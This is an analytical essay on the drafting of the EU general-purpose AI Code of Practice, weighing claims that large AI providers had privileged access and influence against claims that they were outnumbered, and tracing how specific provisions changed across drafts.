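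Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that even some supporters of the inclusive approach saw the pace of the drafting, and the technical knowledge needed to follow it, as barriers to entry. The fast pace meant fewer years of meetings for a small group, but the group had to respond to each draft within two to four weeks.

The comparison is also weak evidence of how much influence a group has once it is inside. Standard-setting depends on building consensus among participants. CSIS described standardisation as the inspiration for the Code, and Caroli urged the drafters to seek consensus in the same way, but in practice the Chairs decided what went in. A consumer group that managed to stay on a standards committee could, in principle, hold out against a clause it disliked, while in the Plenary it could only try to persuade the Chairs.

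### Compared with the Disinformation Code

The Code of Practice on Disinformation, an older voluntary EU code, is a closer comparison. It covers how online platforms, advertisers and others deal with false information. On 1 February 2022, while its signatories were revising it, the consultancy VVA Brussels organised a meeting about the draft. Outside organisations attended, along with representatives of the Commission and several signatories.

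Four digital rights groups objected three weeks later in AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Statement on Stakeholder Inclusion in the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2022). The other three were Access Now, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and European Digital Rights. They reported that:

- they had received selected sections of the draft, at very short notice, but not the whole draft
- the agenda had promised presentations by the signatories on the revised sections, but no one gave them
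- the organisers had not told them in advance which signatories would attend.

The outside groups had to provide the substance of the meeting themselves, by commenting on sections that most had not had time to review properly. In their view, nobody should call this a "stakeholder consultation", as the organisers had at first suggested. They asked for the full draft and adequate time to analyse it. The signatories were due to finish in March, so there was little time left. (The statement dates from 24 February and can't show what the groups received after that.)

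The drafting of the general-purpose AI Code was clearly better on these points. Participants saw three complete drafts and had at least two weeks to comment on each. They could compare the drafts and see whether a passage they had objected to was still there. The four groups could not do this in 2022 because they had never seen a complete version.

Some of the problems recurred, though. Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that deadlines to apply for a speaking slot sometimes passed before they had received the document under discussion. The claim that every draft was public is also true only of the three numbered drafts. Ten days before the final text was published, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end.

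### From a place in the Plenary to influence on the text

Open admission made it harder for any one participant to be heard. According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, each working group had about 300 participants, and ten preselected people, about 3% of the group, could speak at a meeting. Admitting more people would have lowered that share further.

The Commission concluded in its adequacy assessment that the Code took due account of the needs of affected parties. This doesn't settle whether the drafting was open and balanced, because the reasons MediaLaws reports all concern the text. For instance, the copyright measures reflected both what providers could feasibly do and the need to protect rightsholders, and the safety measures covered effects on vulnerable groups. A text could have these features even if the Chairs had never met any of the people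 concerned.

Most of the defence (the open call, the public drafts, the surveys) shows that people could get in and comment. To show that groups had equal influence, the AI Office would need evidence of a different kind:

- whether each group saw the same text at the same time
- how much time each had with the Chairs, and at what stage
- why the Chairs rejected important requests
- how many of each group's requests changed the text, and how much those changes mattered.

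A defender could reply that the Act requires due account of everyone's interests, not equal influence, and that companies that must carry out a measure may deserve more time to give their views on how to do it. That is reasonable, but it is an argument for unequal access, and the AI Office would have to show that companies used the extra access only to discuss how to carry out the measures.

Chatham House praised the "transparent, inclusive process" as a source of lessons for other regulators. It also called for the AI Office and the people who designed the Code to publish a report on the process, covering which meetings should be open or closed and how to handle lobbying by very powerful companies.

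## The case that providers had more say than civil society

At the end of April 2025, while the Chairs were working on the final text, Corporate Europe Observatory published an investigation it had carried out with LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for limits on lobbying. The two groups concluded that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" from early in the drafting and had used them to get a much weaker Code.

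They have strong evidence that providers had better access to the Chairs, partly because the AI Office itself had announced the main difference in access, but less convincing evidence that this access weakened the text.

### What the investigators had to go on

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl interviewed insiders and analysed lobby papers, including confidential ones from Meta, Microsoft and Google. The papers are good evidence of what the companies wanted. Microsoft and Google sent theirs to national governments, whose experts met the Chairs through the AI Board. This gave the two companies an indirect route to the Chairs as well as a direct one.

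The third draft moved towards the companies' position on at least two points: it made assessing the risk of large-scale discrimination optional, and it softened the copyright duties. The papers can't show why the Chairs made these changes. The companies or a government may have persuaded them, or they may have decided for themselves that the earlier wording went beyond the Act.

The interviews cover the meetings that were open to everyone in detail, but contain almost nothing about what happened in the provider workshops. The participants whom the investigators quoted by name came from civil society, think tanks and a writers' association. They quoted no Chair, and no provider describing the workshops. Some sources were also anonymous, which is understandable for people who still had to deal with the AI Office, but readers can't tell how many people made a given complaint.

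At least one complaint seems too strong. The investigators report that the third draft was nearly a month late and arrived without any communication from the AI Office. But the Commission had announced the delay on its website, so participants may have meant that nobody wrote to them directly.

### Two kinds of meeting

The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The reported list of companies invited to the provider workshops included 15 from the United States, "nearly half of the total", so probably a little over 30 were invited. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend. The invited companies included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as European providers such as Mistral AI.

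In the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice drafting process* (2024), the AI Office called the workshops "crucial" because providers could "discuss directly" with the Chairs. Direct discussion was what the other participants mostly lacked. Suppose a meeting leaves an hour for discussion. If 30 companies share it equally, each gets two minutes. In a working group of 300 people, each would get 12 seconds. (Nobody divided the time like this, and a company could send several people, but the difference in scale is real.)

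In the open meetings, participants had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool that lets users upvote questions. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meeting. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression organisation, told the investigators that "the only option" was to react to other speakers with emojis.

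The European Commission described the first round of the same meetings more favourably, writing that participants could give verbal feedback, question the Chairs and answer polls. The two accounts are mostly consistent. A few preselected people spoke and the Chairs answered some questions, while everyone else watched. Van der Geest's phrase "only option" omits the polls and the questions sent in beforehand, but she was right that most people could not reply to what they had just heard.

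Up-voting favoured whichever category had the most people present, so it didn't obviously favour model providers, who were a small minority in these meetings. It also favoured questions that many people shared, so a specialised question, for example about one type of model evaluation, could easily miss the top ten. The investigators' sources also said that "controversial questions would sometimes be side-stepped". If so, the organisers had some control over the discussion even after the vote, but the investigators gave no example.

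Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own but got one only after the third draft. By then the providers were on their fourth round of workshops. Van der Geest said the groups were told at theirs that only minor changes were still possible.

That turned out to be wrong. The final text covered a wider range of systemic risks than the third draft, as civil society had wanted, but it also dropped provisions on publishing safety documents, against its wishes. So the workshop was not necessarily too late to matter. But people who hear that a text is nearly finished will probably ask for less, and the providers had been able to discuss the main choices with the Chairs since before the first draft.

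The Commission did not answer the investigators before they published. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier then told Euronews that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels", as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. This seems inconsistent with the Commission's own website, where it wrote that providers had dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation". The Commission could have defended this extra channel by arguing that providers would have to carry out the measures, but Regnier's answer suggested that there was no extra channel.

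### The promised minutes

The minutes that the AI Office had promised to share could have made up for some of this difference. A rights group could have learned from them which measures providers called unworkable, and responded in its next written comments.

In March 2025, five months after the promise, the Commission wrote on its website that the AI Office "is ensuring transparency into these discussions". The page linked to the drafts and a list of participating organisations, but not to any minutes. A month later, sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants had not received the minutes.

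The Commission holds minutes of some workshops. In December 2025 the researcher Mateus Carvalho used AsktheEU, a website for public requests to EU institutions, to ask it for documents on the drafting. The Commission replied in February 2026 with a list of the kinds of documents it had and asked Carvalho to narrow the request to 15 of them. Carvalho's answer refers to about five sets of workshop minutes. That is close to the number of provider workshop rounds, but the correspondence does not show which workshops the minutes cover. The Commission later sent three replies with 17 attachments in all, but the public record does not show whether they included the minutes.

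The AI Office probably wrote the minutes, but whether it sent them out is disputed. It could have sent them after April 2025, but by then participants could no longer use them in written comments.

Participants also had trouble finding out who else was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants but did not get one, and wrote down the names on the screen during meetings to look people up afterwards and find possible allies. The public list of organisations would have helped identify some of them, but not the academics and other experts who had joined as individuals. According to Carvalho's letter, the Commission had a list of all participants by February 2026.

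The Commission has said that members of the committee that writes harmonised standards under the AI Act share minutes and a list of participants among themselves, although the public cannot see them. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, cited this statement in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a September 2025 letter opening an inquiry into whether the standards work is open enough. In this respect, members of the often-criticised committee were better informed than participants in the Code seem to have been.

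Alexander Peukert, who co-chaired the work on copyright, was more open than the AI Office required. He kept a public record of the meetings he held in that role, with the date, place, organisation and subject of each. But that record, Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*, refers readers to the Commission's website for the official workshops, so it cannot replace the missing minutes.

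### Staff and time

Many civil society organisations had one or two people to follow the entire process. In the second round, all the working group meetings and the deadline for written comments fell in the same week. A company could send its copyright lawyer to one meeting and a safety engineer to another, while a small organisation had to skip some meetings or attend them all and write its comments at night.

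An anonymous source at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology firms had more policy staff than "all civil society organisations have combined". The source gave no figures, and the staff who worked on the Code would be hard to count separately. The general point is still plausible, given how many small organisations answered the consultation.

The AI Office did not cause this difference in resources and could not have removed it, but it could have reduced its effect. Small organisations would have benefited most from longer comment periods and from receiving documents before the deadline for requesting a speaking slot. Payment for taking part would also have helped.

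The European Writers' Council complained about the pace in a private letter to Commissioner Virkkunen, calling it a "rushed procedure" and "highly inappropriate". It also wrote a public letter on 21 March 2025 with associations of journalists and literary translators. That letter, recorded in the European Federation of Journalists' *Not fit for purpose* (2025), was mainly about the content of the third draft, which the signatories called "toxic" and "industry-friendly".

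The short deadlines were hard on everyone, including the unpaid Chairs, and providers also had complaints about the drafts. But a short deadline is a smaller problem for an organisation that will meet the Chairs again the following week and can raise whatever it left out.

### Leaving or staying

Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the drafting on 2 April 2025. According to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*, it left because of "the absence of safeguards for the right to information" and the technology industry's "overwhelming influence in the process". It was particularly worried about deepfakes and mass disinformation. Eunews (2025) connected its departure with a warning a week earlier from the European Parliament's four majority groups, which feared that the Commission was diluting the rules in favour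 of technology companies.

The organisation left three days after the last deadline for written comments, so it gave up little formal opportunity to influence the Code, and its departure drew attention to its objections. The departure is also weaker evidence about the process than it may seem, because one of the organisation's two reasons was about the text. An organisation may leave after losing an argument it cares about even if the procedure was fair.

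Others who were just as unhappy stayed. A civil society representative told the investigators that by staying involved, groups let the Commission "rubber stamp" the result, but that the minimum requirements might fall further if they left. Providers did not face the same dilemma, because they had some leverage from outside the process by threatening not to sign.

The more than 1,400 people the AI Office thanked for taking part included some who thought the process was unfair and stayed to limit the damage.

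### The consultants

The AI Office did not run the process alone. It hired three organisations to support the drafting under an existing framework contract. Wavestone, a French consultancy, led the group, and the others were the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. An earlier press report had stated that Wavestone had no providers of general-purpose models among its clients. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found business ties between all three and such providers:

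| Organisation | Reported ties | Reply to the investigators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wavestone | Microsoft chose it in 2023 to help bring its Copilot assistant into French companies, and gave it a partner award in 2024. It also worked with Google Cloud and was a partner of Amazon's cloud business. | Declined to name its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and did not answer questions about conflicts |
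| Intellera | Accenture bought it in April 2024. Accenture called itself "a key partner" of companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. | None |
| CEPS | Its corporate members included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Membership cost €15,000 to €30,000 a year. | None |

The earlier statement about Wavestone may still be literally true. Companies that use Microsoft's software pay the consultancy that installs it, so Microsoft can be the consultancy's partner without being its client. Even so, Wavestone would have had a reason to stay on good terms with Microsoft.

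It is less clear that these ties gave the consultants an interest in a weak Code. Wavestone also advised companies on complying with the AI Act, and stricter or more complicated rules would mean more of that work.

How much the ties matter depends on what the consultants did. Insiders said they managed relations with participants, handled external communications and collected questions to prepare for meetings. These tasks gave them limited influence over the text. But the same insiders said they also reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting. The Chairs had so little time between the first two drafts that they may well have relied on summaries. Someone who summarises a comment can make it look marginal by giving it half a sentence, though the investigators did not show that this happened.

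Christoph Demmke, professor of public management at the University of Vaasa in Finland, told the investigators that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants. Demmke said ties to companies do "not necessarily and automatically" amount to a conflict of interest, but may be problematic "from a political, democratic or representative point of view". Demmke asked whether the three organisations had declared their ties, and whether the Commission had accepted their declarations or made its own checks. The Commission had asked bidders to declare any conflict, but neither it nor the consultants told the investigators what the bidders had declared.

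The two campaign groups said they would complain to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 4 June 2025 about Wavestone and Intellera. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the Commission had still not answered their follow-up questions. The groups argued that the Commission should reject a consultancy with "a vested commercial interest". The test in the Commission's tender documents was narrower, ruling out conflicting interests "which may negatively affect the contract performance", as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Under that wording, the Commission could accept a consultancy with commercial ties if it had good reason to think they would not affect the work.

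Two earlier cases suggest what the groups could hope for. In 2020 the European Ombudsman, then Emily O'Reilly, examined the Commission's contract with the asset manager BlackRock. She found that the Commission could have done more to check for a conflict of interest, but saw the underlying problem in the EU's procurement rules. In 2023 the Commission ended a consultancy's contract for a study on merger policy because people might see the outcome as biased, and the Ombudsman then closed the case. The consultants in both cases were advising on policy in their own names, whereas independent Chairs wrote the Code, which makes a conflict among the support staff less serious.

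The 2025 complaint does not appear to have led to a published decision. In 2026 Anjinho described three ongoing inquiries about AI, none of them about the consultants (The Brussels Times, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*). One, on the standards work, also followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. Another concerns possible gaps between the AI Act and a related code of practice, for example on reporting energy use.

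Some evidence that could settle the dispute exists. In the same correspondence with Carvalho, the Commission listed about eight documents relating to the contract, including progress reports and a final report. Someone with access to any summaries could also compare them with the original comments.

### The last weeks

On 30 June 2025, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati wrote that a small number of leading US companies had held bilateral meetings and received "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". This was a more serious charge than unequal meetings. Nemitz had retired that year as a director and principal adviser at the Commission, and Oueslati worked at The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit that followed the drafting closely. Both were well placed to hear about such contacts, but they named no companies and gave no source. Regnier had denied favouritism two months earlier,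 so that denial could not have covered these events.

Other evidence makes it plausible that providers knew more than the rest of the Plenary. A timeline from the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) appears to put a provider workshop on 2 July, one day before the closing session for all participants. Members of the European Parliament complained that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft.

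The other participants learned of the key changes from a presentation at the closing session on 3 July. One was the removal of the provisions on public transparency, which the organisers said had no legal basis in the AI Act. The next day the European Writers' Council, The Future Society, several AI safety groups and a few academics asked the Commission to restore them. The Commission published the Code six days later. These groups and academics could object to the removal because they had heard about it, but they had no chance to comment on the final wording.

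The two versions of the late-access claim describe different problems. If the AI Office showed the text to most providers, it extended the preference it had given them all along, at a point when other participants had no draft to comment on. If it showed the text only to a few American companies, it also disadvantaged European providers such as Mistral AI, and the argument that it needed to consult the companies bound by the Code would not explain the choice. The record of who received the last draft, and when, would show which version is right.

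## The case that providers were outnumbered and the drafts went too far

At a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that in the drafting "model developers [were] heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Corporate Europe Observatory, which reported the complaint, thought only "a superficial reading" could support it. But Google was right about the numbers, because the companies that would have to follow the Code were a small minority of those commenting on it. *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025) reports that CCIA, a lobby group for large technology companies, put providers at 5% of the 1,000 or so interest groups involved. Judging by the number of companies invited to the provider workshops, providers made up about 8% of the approved organisations.

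However, groups within the majority, such as picture agencies and AI safety groups, wanted different things from the Code. Many participants were businesses, and in the 2024 consultation, industry as a whole sent twice as many submissions as civil society.

Google's German subsidiary also told the German finance ministry that the working groups were "led by members of civil society". This is misleading because the independent Chairs led the groups, and one Chair had worked at Google's AI laboratory.

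### What the companies told German ministries

Much of the detail in the industry's case comes from papers in the German parliament's lobby register, which also covers lobbying of the federal government. Two entries identify who filed them: Google Germany's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) and Microsoft Deutschland's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). Four of the papers set out most of the argument:

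- Microsoft sent *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025.
- Google sent *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, the paper with the remark about civil society, to the finance ministry on 17 February.
- Google also filed *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which went to the digital ministry on 25 February. Several providers endorsed this joint paper, but it does not name them.
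- Microsoft sent *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* to the economics ministry on 8 April, nine days after written comments on that draft had closed.

Some passages in the joint paper match Microsoft's February paper word for word, so Microsoft was probably one of the endorsers. Corporate Europe Observatory had noticed identical wording in Google's and Microsoft's papers and concluded that the two competitors were coordinating. The companies were clearly coordinating, but civil society groups wrote joint letters too.

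### Did the drafts go beyond the Act?

Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. The legal argument for this is that the Code could specify how to meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55, but the Chairs had no authority to add new ones. Google objected in particular to ideas that legislators had "debated and rejected" while negotiating the Act.

The companies gave many examples. These are some of the more specific ones:

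- The third draft asked providers to document the computing power a model uses when it answers users. Microsoft argued that the Act covers only the computing power used to develop the model.
- It also asked them to report "near-misses", while the Act, according to Microsoft, covers only confirmed serious incidents.
- The second draft committed signatories to following AI Office guidance and templates that did not exist yet. The providers were willing only to commit to considering them.
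- Its copyright measures would, in the providers' view, have let the AI Office interpret copyright law, which is the courts' job, and made developers prove that they had not infringed it.
- The third draft required outside assessment of some models. Microsoft pointed out that Recital 114 of the Act allows internal or external testing.

One reply is that a code has to add detail to be useful. The Act lists no tests for systemic risk, so any list in the Code goes beyond the Act's wording. The Code is also optional. In the statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Safety and Security Chairs described their chapter as specifying "a way of complying", so a provider could choose another way. The Code could therefore call for external testing even if good internal testing would also satisfy the Act.

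This reply works only if companies can realistically comply in other ways. According to Haeck, the Commission had warned that life could be more complicated for companies that didn't sign. The lawmaker Brando Benifei wanted the obligations behind the Code to be "somehow applicable" to them as well. The companies' objection became stronger as the Code came closer to being compulsory.

Some of the Act's negotiators also disagreed with the companies about what legislators had intended. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they objected that the draft made it voluntary to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They wrote that this "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", the deal between the EU institutions on the final text of the Act. On this point they thought the draft required less than the Act. Neither their recollections nor Google's account of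 what they had rejected would bind a court.

I find it hard to treat "beyond the Act" as one objection, because the examples differ so much.

 The objection is strongest where the Act is specific, as with the computing power used in development. It is weaker on external testing, because the Code can reasonably specify when internal testing is not enough. Microsoft's use of Recital 114 also sits awkwardly with its February paper, in which it complained that the second draft treated recitals as if they were enforceable duties. (The two positions are compatible if recitals can help to interpret a duty but not create one.)

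### Does reporting take people away from safety work?

The second draft would have required signatories to report every six months on whether they were following their Frameworks and whether their measures were adequate. Microsoft warned that this would "divert AI safety engineering and research resources towards producing redundant documentation" and wanted updates only after major shifts in a model's risk profile. In the joint paper, providers made the same argument about repeating evaluations every six months. A provider with five models above the compute threshold would have had to do this ten times a year, even if none of the models had changed.

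Microsoft objected to the third draft's requirement that providers submit capability forecasts and plans for reducing risk four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model, which in most cases would be before training had finished. It expected these submissions to be "premature, incomplete, and misleading".

There are good reasons for fixed dates, however. If only a major change triggers a report, the provider decides what counts as major. A model's risk can also rise without any change to the model, for instance when users find a new way around its safeguards. And even a poor forecast made during training reaches the regulator while the provider can still easily change its plans.

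Neither Google nor Microsoft estimated in its own papers how many hours the reports would take. Both could hire more people, although experienced safety researchers are scarce. Nemitz and Oueslati, who were sceptical of such complaints in general, recalled that Google once said it could not handle takedowns under the right to be forgotten and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. This example is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that six months was the right interval.

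The providers used their strongest language about outside access to models. The second draft would have given external evaluators "white-box" access to a model's internal workings, or more limited "grey-box" access. The joint paper called these measures "a red line". The providers wanted evaluators to use only an API, which would let them send the model inputs and receive its outputs, and did not want them to publish their results.

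The security concern is real, since wider access creates more opportunities to steal a model's weights. But it does not explain the restriction on publishing, because a provider could remove sensitive details from a report and still let the evaluator publish the conclusions. Together, the two requests would have left the public relying largely on the provider's own account of a model.

### The US government's letter

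In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code as then drafted. The letter also went to several European governments, according to Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025). The Mission called the Code too burdensome and asked the EU to pause implementation of the entire AI Act unless the EU addressed American concerns. This went further than the four company papers, which asked only for changes to the Code.

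Haeck, whose newspaper obtained the letter, found many of the companies' objections in it, including the argument that parts of the Code "are not found in the AI Act". This overlap doesn't show that companies asked for the letter. An EU official told Euronews that American companies were "very proactive" in the drafting and did not seem to be pulling back because of the change of administration. Nemitz and Oueslati thought that companies were using their refusal to sign the Code to show support for the US government.

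The government's backing still made the companies' objections harder to ignore. In February, President Trump had threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. The EU did not grant the pause, and providers' obligations took effect on schedule in August.

### Why a small minority can have a lot of influence

Being outnumbered mattered less because participants did not vote. The Chairs decided what went into the text, so a provider needed to persuade only them, and it could try to do so in the provider workshops. Headcount is also a poor measure of resources. Google Germany alone filed six papers on the Code between October 2024 and February 2025, one of them 102 pages long.

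Providers also had leverage that other participants lacked. Drafting continued after Reporters Without Borders walked out, but if Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had all refused to sign, the Code would have covered few of the most advanced models. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without their signatures, so the Commission would give the companies "enough to get them to sign".

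Companies used this. The providers behind the joint paper linked their requests to the Code being "broadly adopted". In May 2025 EuroISPA (2025), an association of internet service providers, published a joint industry statement asking for a "significantly simpler, less prescriptive" text and warning that the Code might otherwise "deter participation".

Providers had limited leverage from being able to refuse to sign the Code. A company that refused would still have the same duties under the Act, and would lose the lighter scrutiny and smaller fines that signatories could expect, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The leverage was also mostly collective, because the Code could survive one refusal but probably not five, and small providers had little of it.

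Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission was not using all its leverage, since it could adopt the Code without the companies' signatures. The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, so a threat not to sign may be more effective when the AI Office revises the Code.

### Who signed

About 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, as reported in Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's list from September 2026 is shorter:

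| Signed | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Whole Code, best-known signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Whole Code, other signatories | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |

Meta, Apple and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories. A company's absence is not necessarily a refusal, since it can sign at any time. Many of the companies that did sign probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter places little burden on them.

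Several large signatories were unenthusiastic. Google signed while warning about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. CIO Dive (2025) reported that Microsoft wanted to build trust in its models but thought the Act "would benefit from simplification". OpenAI saw the Code as a practical way to meet the rules and expand in Europe. xAI supported the safety part but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

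Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, announced in February 2025 that the company would not sign because of problems with the draft at the time. Meta publicly objected that the requirements went beyond the Act. It rejected the final version in July, about a week after publication (Reuters, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*, 2025).

Trade associations disagreed about the final text. CCIA thought it still put signatories "at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories" and that the copyright section had worsened. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft among others, saw "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act". Stieffatre's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* reports both reactions. Amazon and Google, which CCIA represents, signed within three weeks, so they evidently expected the benefits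 of signing to outweigh any disadvantage.

### What the refusals show

Meta refused to sign the Code and xAI did not sign all three chapters, which is good evidence that providers did not dictate it. If the final text had given the industry everything it wanted, Meta would have had little reason to refuse and xAI would probably have signed every chapter.

Refusals to sign are poor evidence of how much influence the providers had, because a provider that gets what it wants by threatening to refuse will then sign. Google cast doubt on its participation in early 2025, then signed in July, saying the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals than where it began". The threat may have worked, or the Chairs may simply have found some of Google's arguments convincing.

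The timing gives some support to the first explanation. About a week after Meta and Google criticised the Code in February, Commissioner Virkkunen promised that it would not create "any extra burden". The third draft followed a month later. But Virkkunen did not write the drafts, and the Commission was already trying to reduce regulation in other areas.

Nemitz and Oueslati cited Meta's early announcement, in February, that it would not sign as proof that signatures had little to do with the Code's content. But the day after the Code was published, Stieffatre reported that Meta was still studying the text and had not decided. If so, the February refusal was not final, and the Commission had a reason to keep trying to persuade Meta until the end.

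## Whose requests changed the text

A company's decision to sign or refuse shows what it thought of the final Code, but not which of its requests the Chairs had accepted. Comparing each group's requests with the successive drafts tests this more directly. Political scientists who study lobbying call this measuring "preference attainment". It shows who got what they wanted, but not whether they got it because they asked.

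The three accounts of the drafting imply different outcomes. If providers dominated, the Chairs should have granted the requests that mattered most to providers, even when other groups objected. If the other participants had more influence because there were more of them, the text should have become stricter. If the Chairs weighed only the arguments, the results should be mixed.

| Provision | Second draft, December 2024 | What providers asked for | Third draft and final text |
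| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Every signatory must treat it as a systemic risk | Google and Microsoft: make it optional | Optional in the third draft. In the final text, providers must consider discrimination but can conclude that it is not a systemic risk. |
| Copyright checks on third-party datasets | "Copyright due diligence" | Microsoft: delete the measure | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" in the third draft. No separate measure in the final text. |
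| Testing by independent external evaluators | Before release, for some risks | Joint paper: access only through an API, no publication of results | Before release, with two exceptions. Deeper access "as appropriate", and protection for evaluators who publish. |
| Regular updates | Reassessment "at least every six months" | Microsoft: updates only after major shifts in risk | Six-monthly Model Report updates for the most capable models, with exceptions |
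| Publication of Frameworks and Model Reports | Both, with redactions | Less publication | Summaries only, and only if "necessary" for dealing with systemic risk |
| Key performance indicators | More than 60 | Microsoft: no fixed percentages of engineering hours, more focus on outcomes | None from the third draft on |

Five of the six provisions ended up less strict than in the second draft, and the sixth, on external evaluation, stayed about as strict. The text therefore mostly changed in the providers' favour, which fits the view that they had influence out of proportion to their numbers.

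But the second draft is a difficult baseline because it contained many tentative ideas, and such a draft will probably get shorter regardless of who comments on it. The Chairs had just added a lot of detail, and they warned participants that including feedback at that stage "does not guarantee its inclusion in the final Code".

### Discrimination and other fundamental rights

The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as one of six systemic risks, according to *EU's draft AI Code*, a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The second draft, published by the European Commission, listed five, with this one narrowed to "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Every signatory would have had to treat it as a systemic risk, along with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

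The Chairs put privacy, child sexual abuse material and other fundamental-rights risks on a secondary list. Their instructions for this list were inconsistent, because signatories "commit to considering" its risks in one place but are only "invited to draw from" them in another.

Google and Microsoft wanted the Chairs to make discrimination an optional risk too. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found the request "in identical wording" in both companies' lobby papers. The companies must have written the passage together or copied it from a common source, such as a trade association's draft. The two requests are therefore one argument, although a ministry that received both papers might have thought that two competitors had reached the same view independently. The matching wording doesn't show that the Chairs acted on the request.

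In the third draft, the Chairs gave the companies what they wanted by moving discrimination to a list of "other types of risk for potential consideration". A provider would have to check for it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model.

The companies' request is one possible cause, and the AI Act is another. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A much weaker model can also discriminate, for example by giving job applicants with foreign names lower scores. A lawyer could therefore have advised the Chairs to take discrimination off the mandatory list even if no company had asked. The Chairs' own explanation, as reported in CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), was that other laws were better suited to such risks. (CDT is the Center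 for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group.)

CDT disagreed with this narrow reading. The same definition covers negative effects on fundamental rights, and the Act refers to international approaches that count harmful bias and discrimination among the risks. CDT also argued that the most advanced models would amplify existing risks because so many applications depend on them. Both readings have some basis in the Act, so the legal argument alone doesn't explain why the Chairs changed their minds between December and March.

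The AI Office may also have played a part. In a note printed in the second draft, it suggested that the list of risks "might ultimately be better placed" in its own guidelines, because systemic risk has to be defined the same way for all providers, whether or not they sign the Code. So it already had doubts about the list before the companies could comment on that draft.

Civil society groups objected to the new list in a joint letter published by CDT (2025). They argued that the list departed from an international scientific report on AI safety, which counts risks to fundamental rights among those of general-purpose AI. Several of the Act's negotiators also complained to Commissioner Virkkunen.

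Appendix 1 of the final text, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, restored part of what the Chairs had taken out:

- "Risks to fundamental rights" are one of five types of risk that every signatory must use when it compiles its initial list. The examples it must draw on include non-discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material.
- Discriminatory bias is among the possible sources of systemic risk, as are capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights".
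- Discrimination did not return to the list of risks that every signatory must treat as systemic. That list now has four entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation.

Suppose thousands of employers use a model to rank job applicants, and it gives lower scores to people with foreign names. The second draft would have required the provider to treat this as a systemic risk. Under the final text, the provider must put the risk on its initial list but can then remove it, for instance because a far weaker model would show the same bias. The provider must explain in its Model Report how it identified systemic risks, so the AI Office can at least question the decision.

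The final text is weaker on discrimination than the second draft but stronger than the third. It is at least as strong as the second draft on privacy and the other rights from the old secondary list, because signatories can no longer treat that list as optional.

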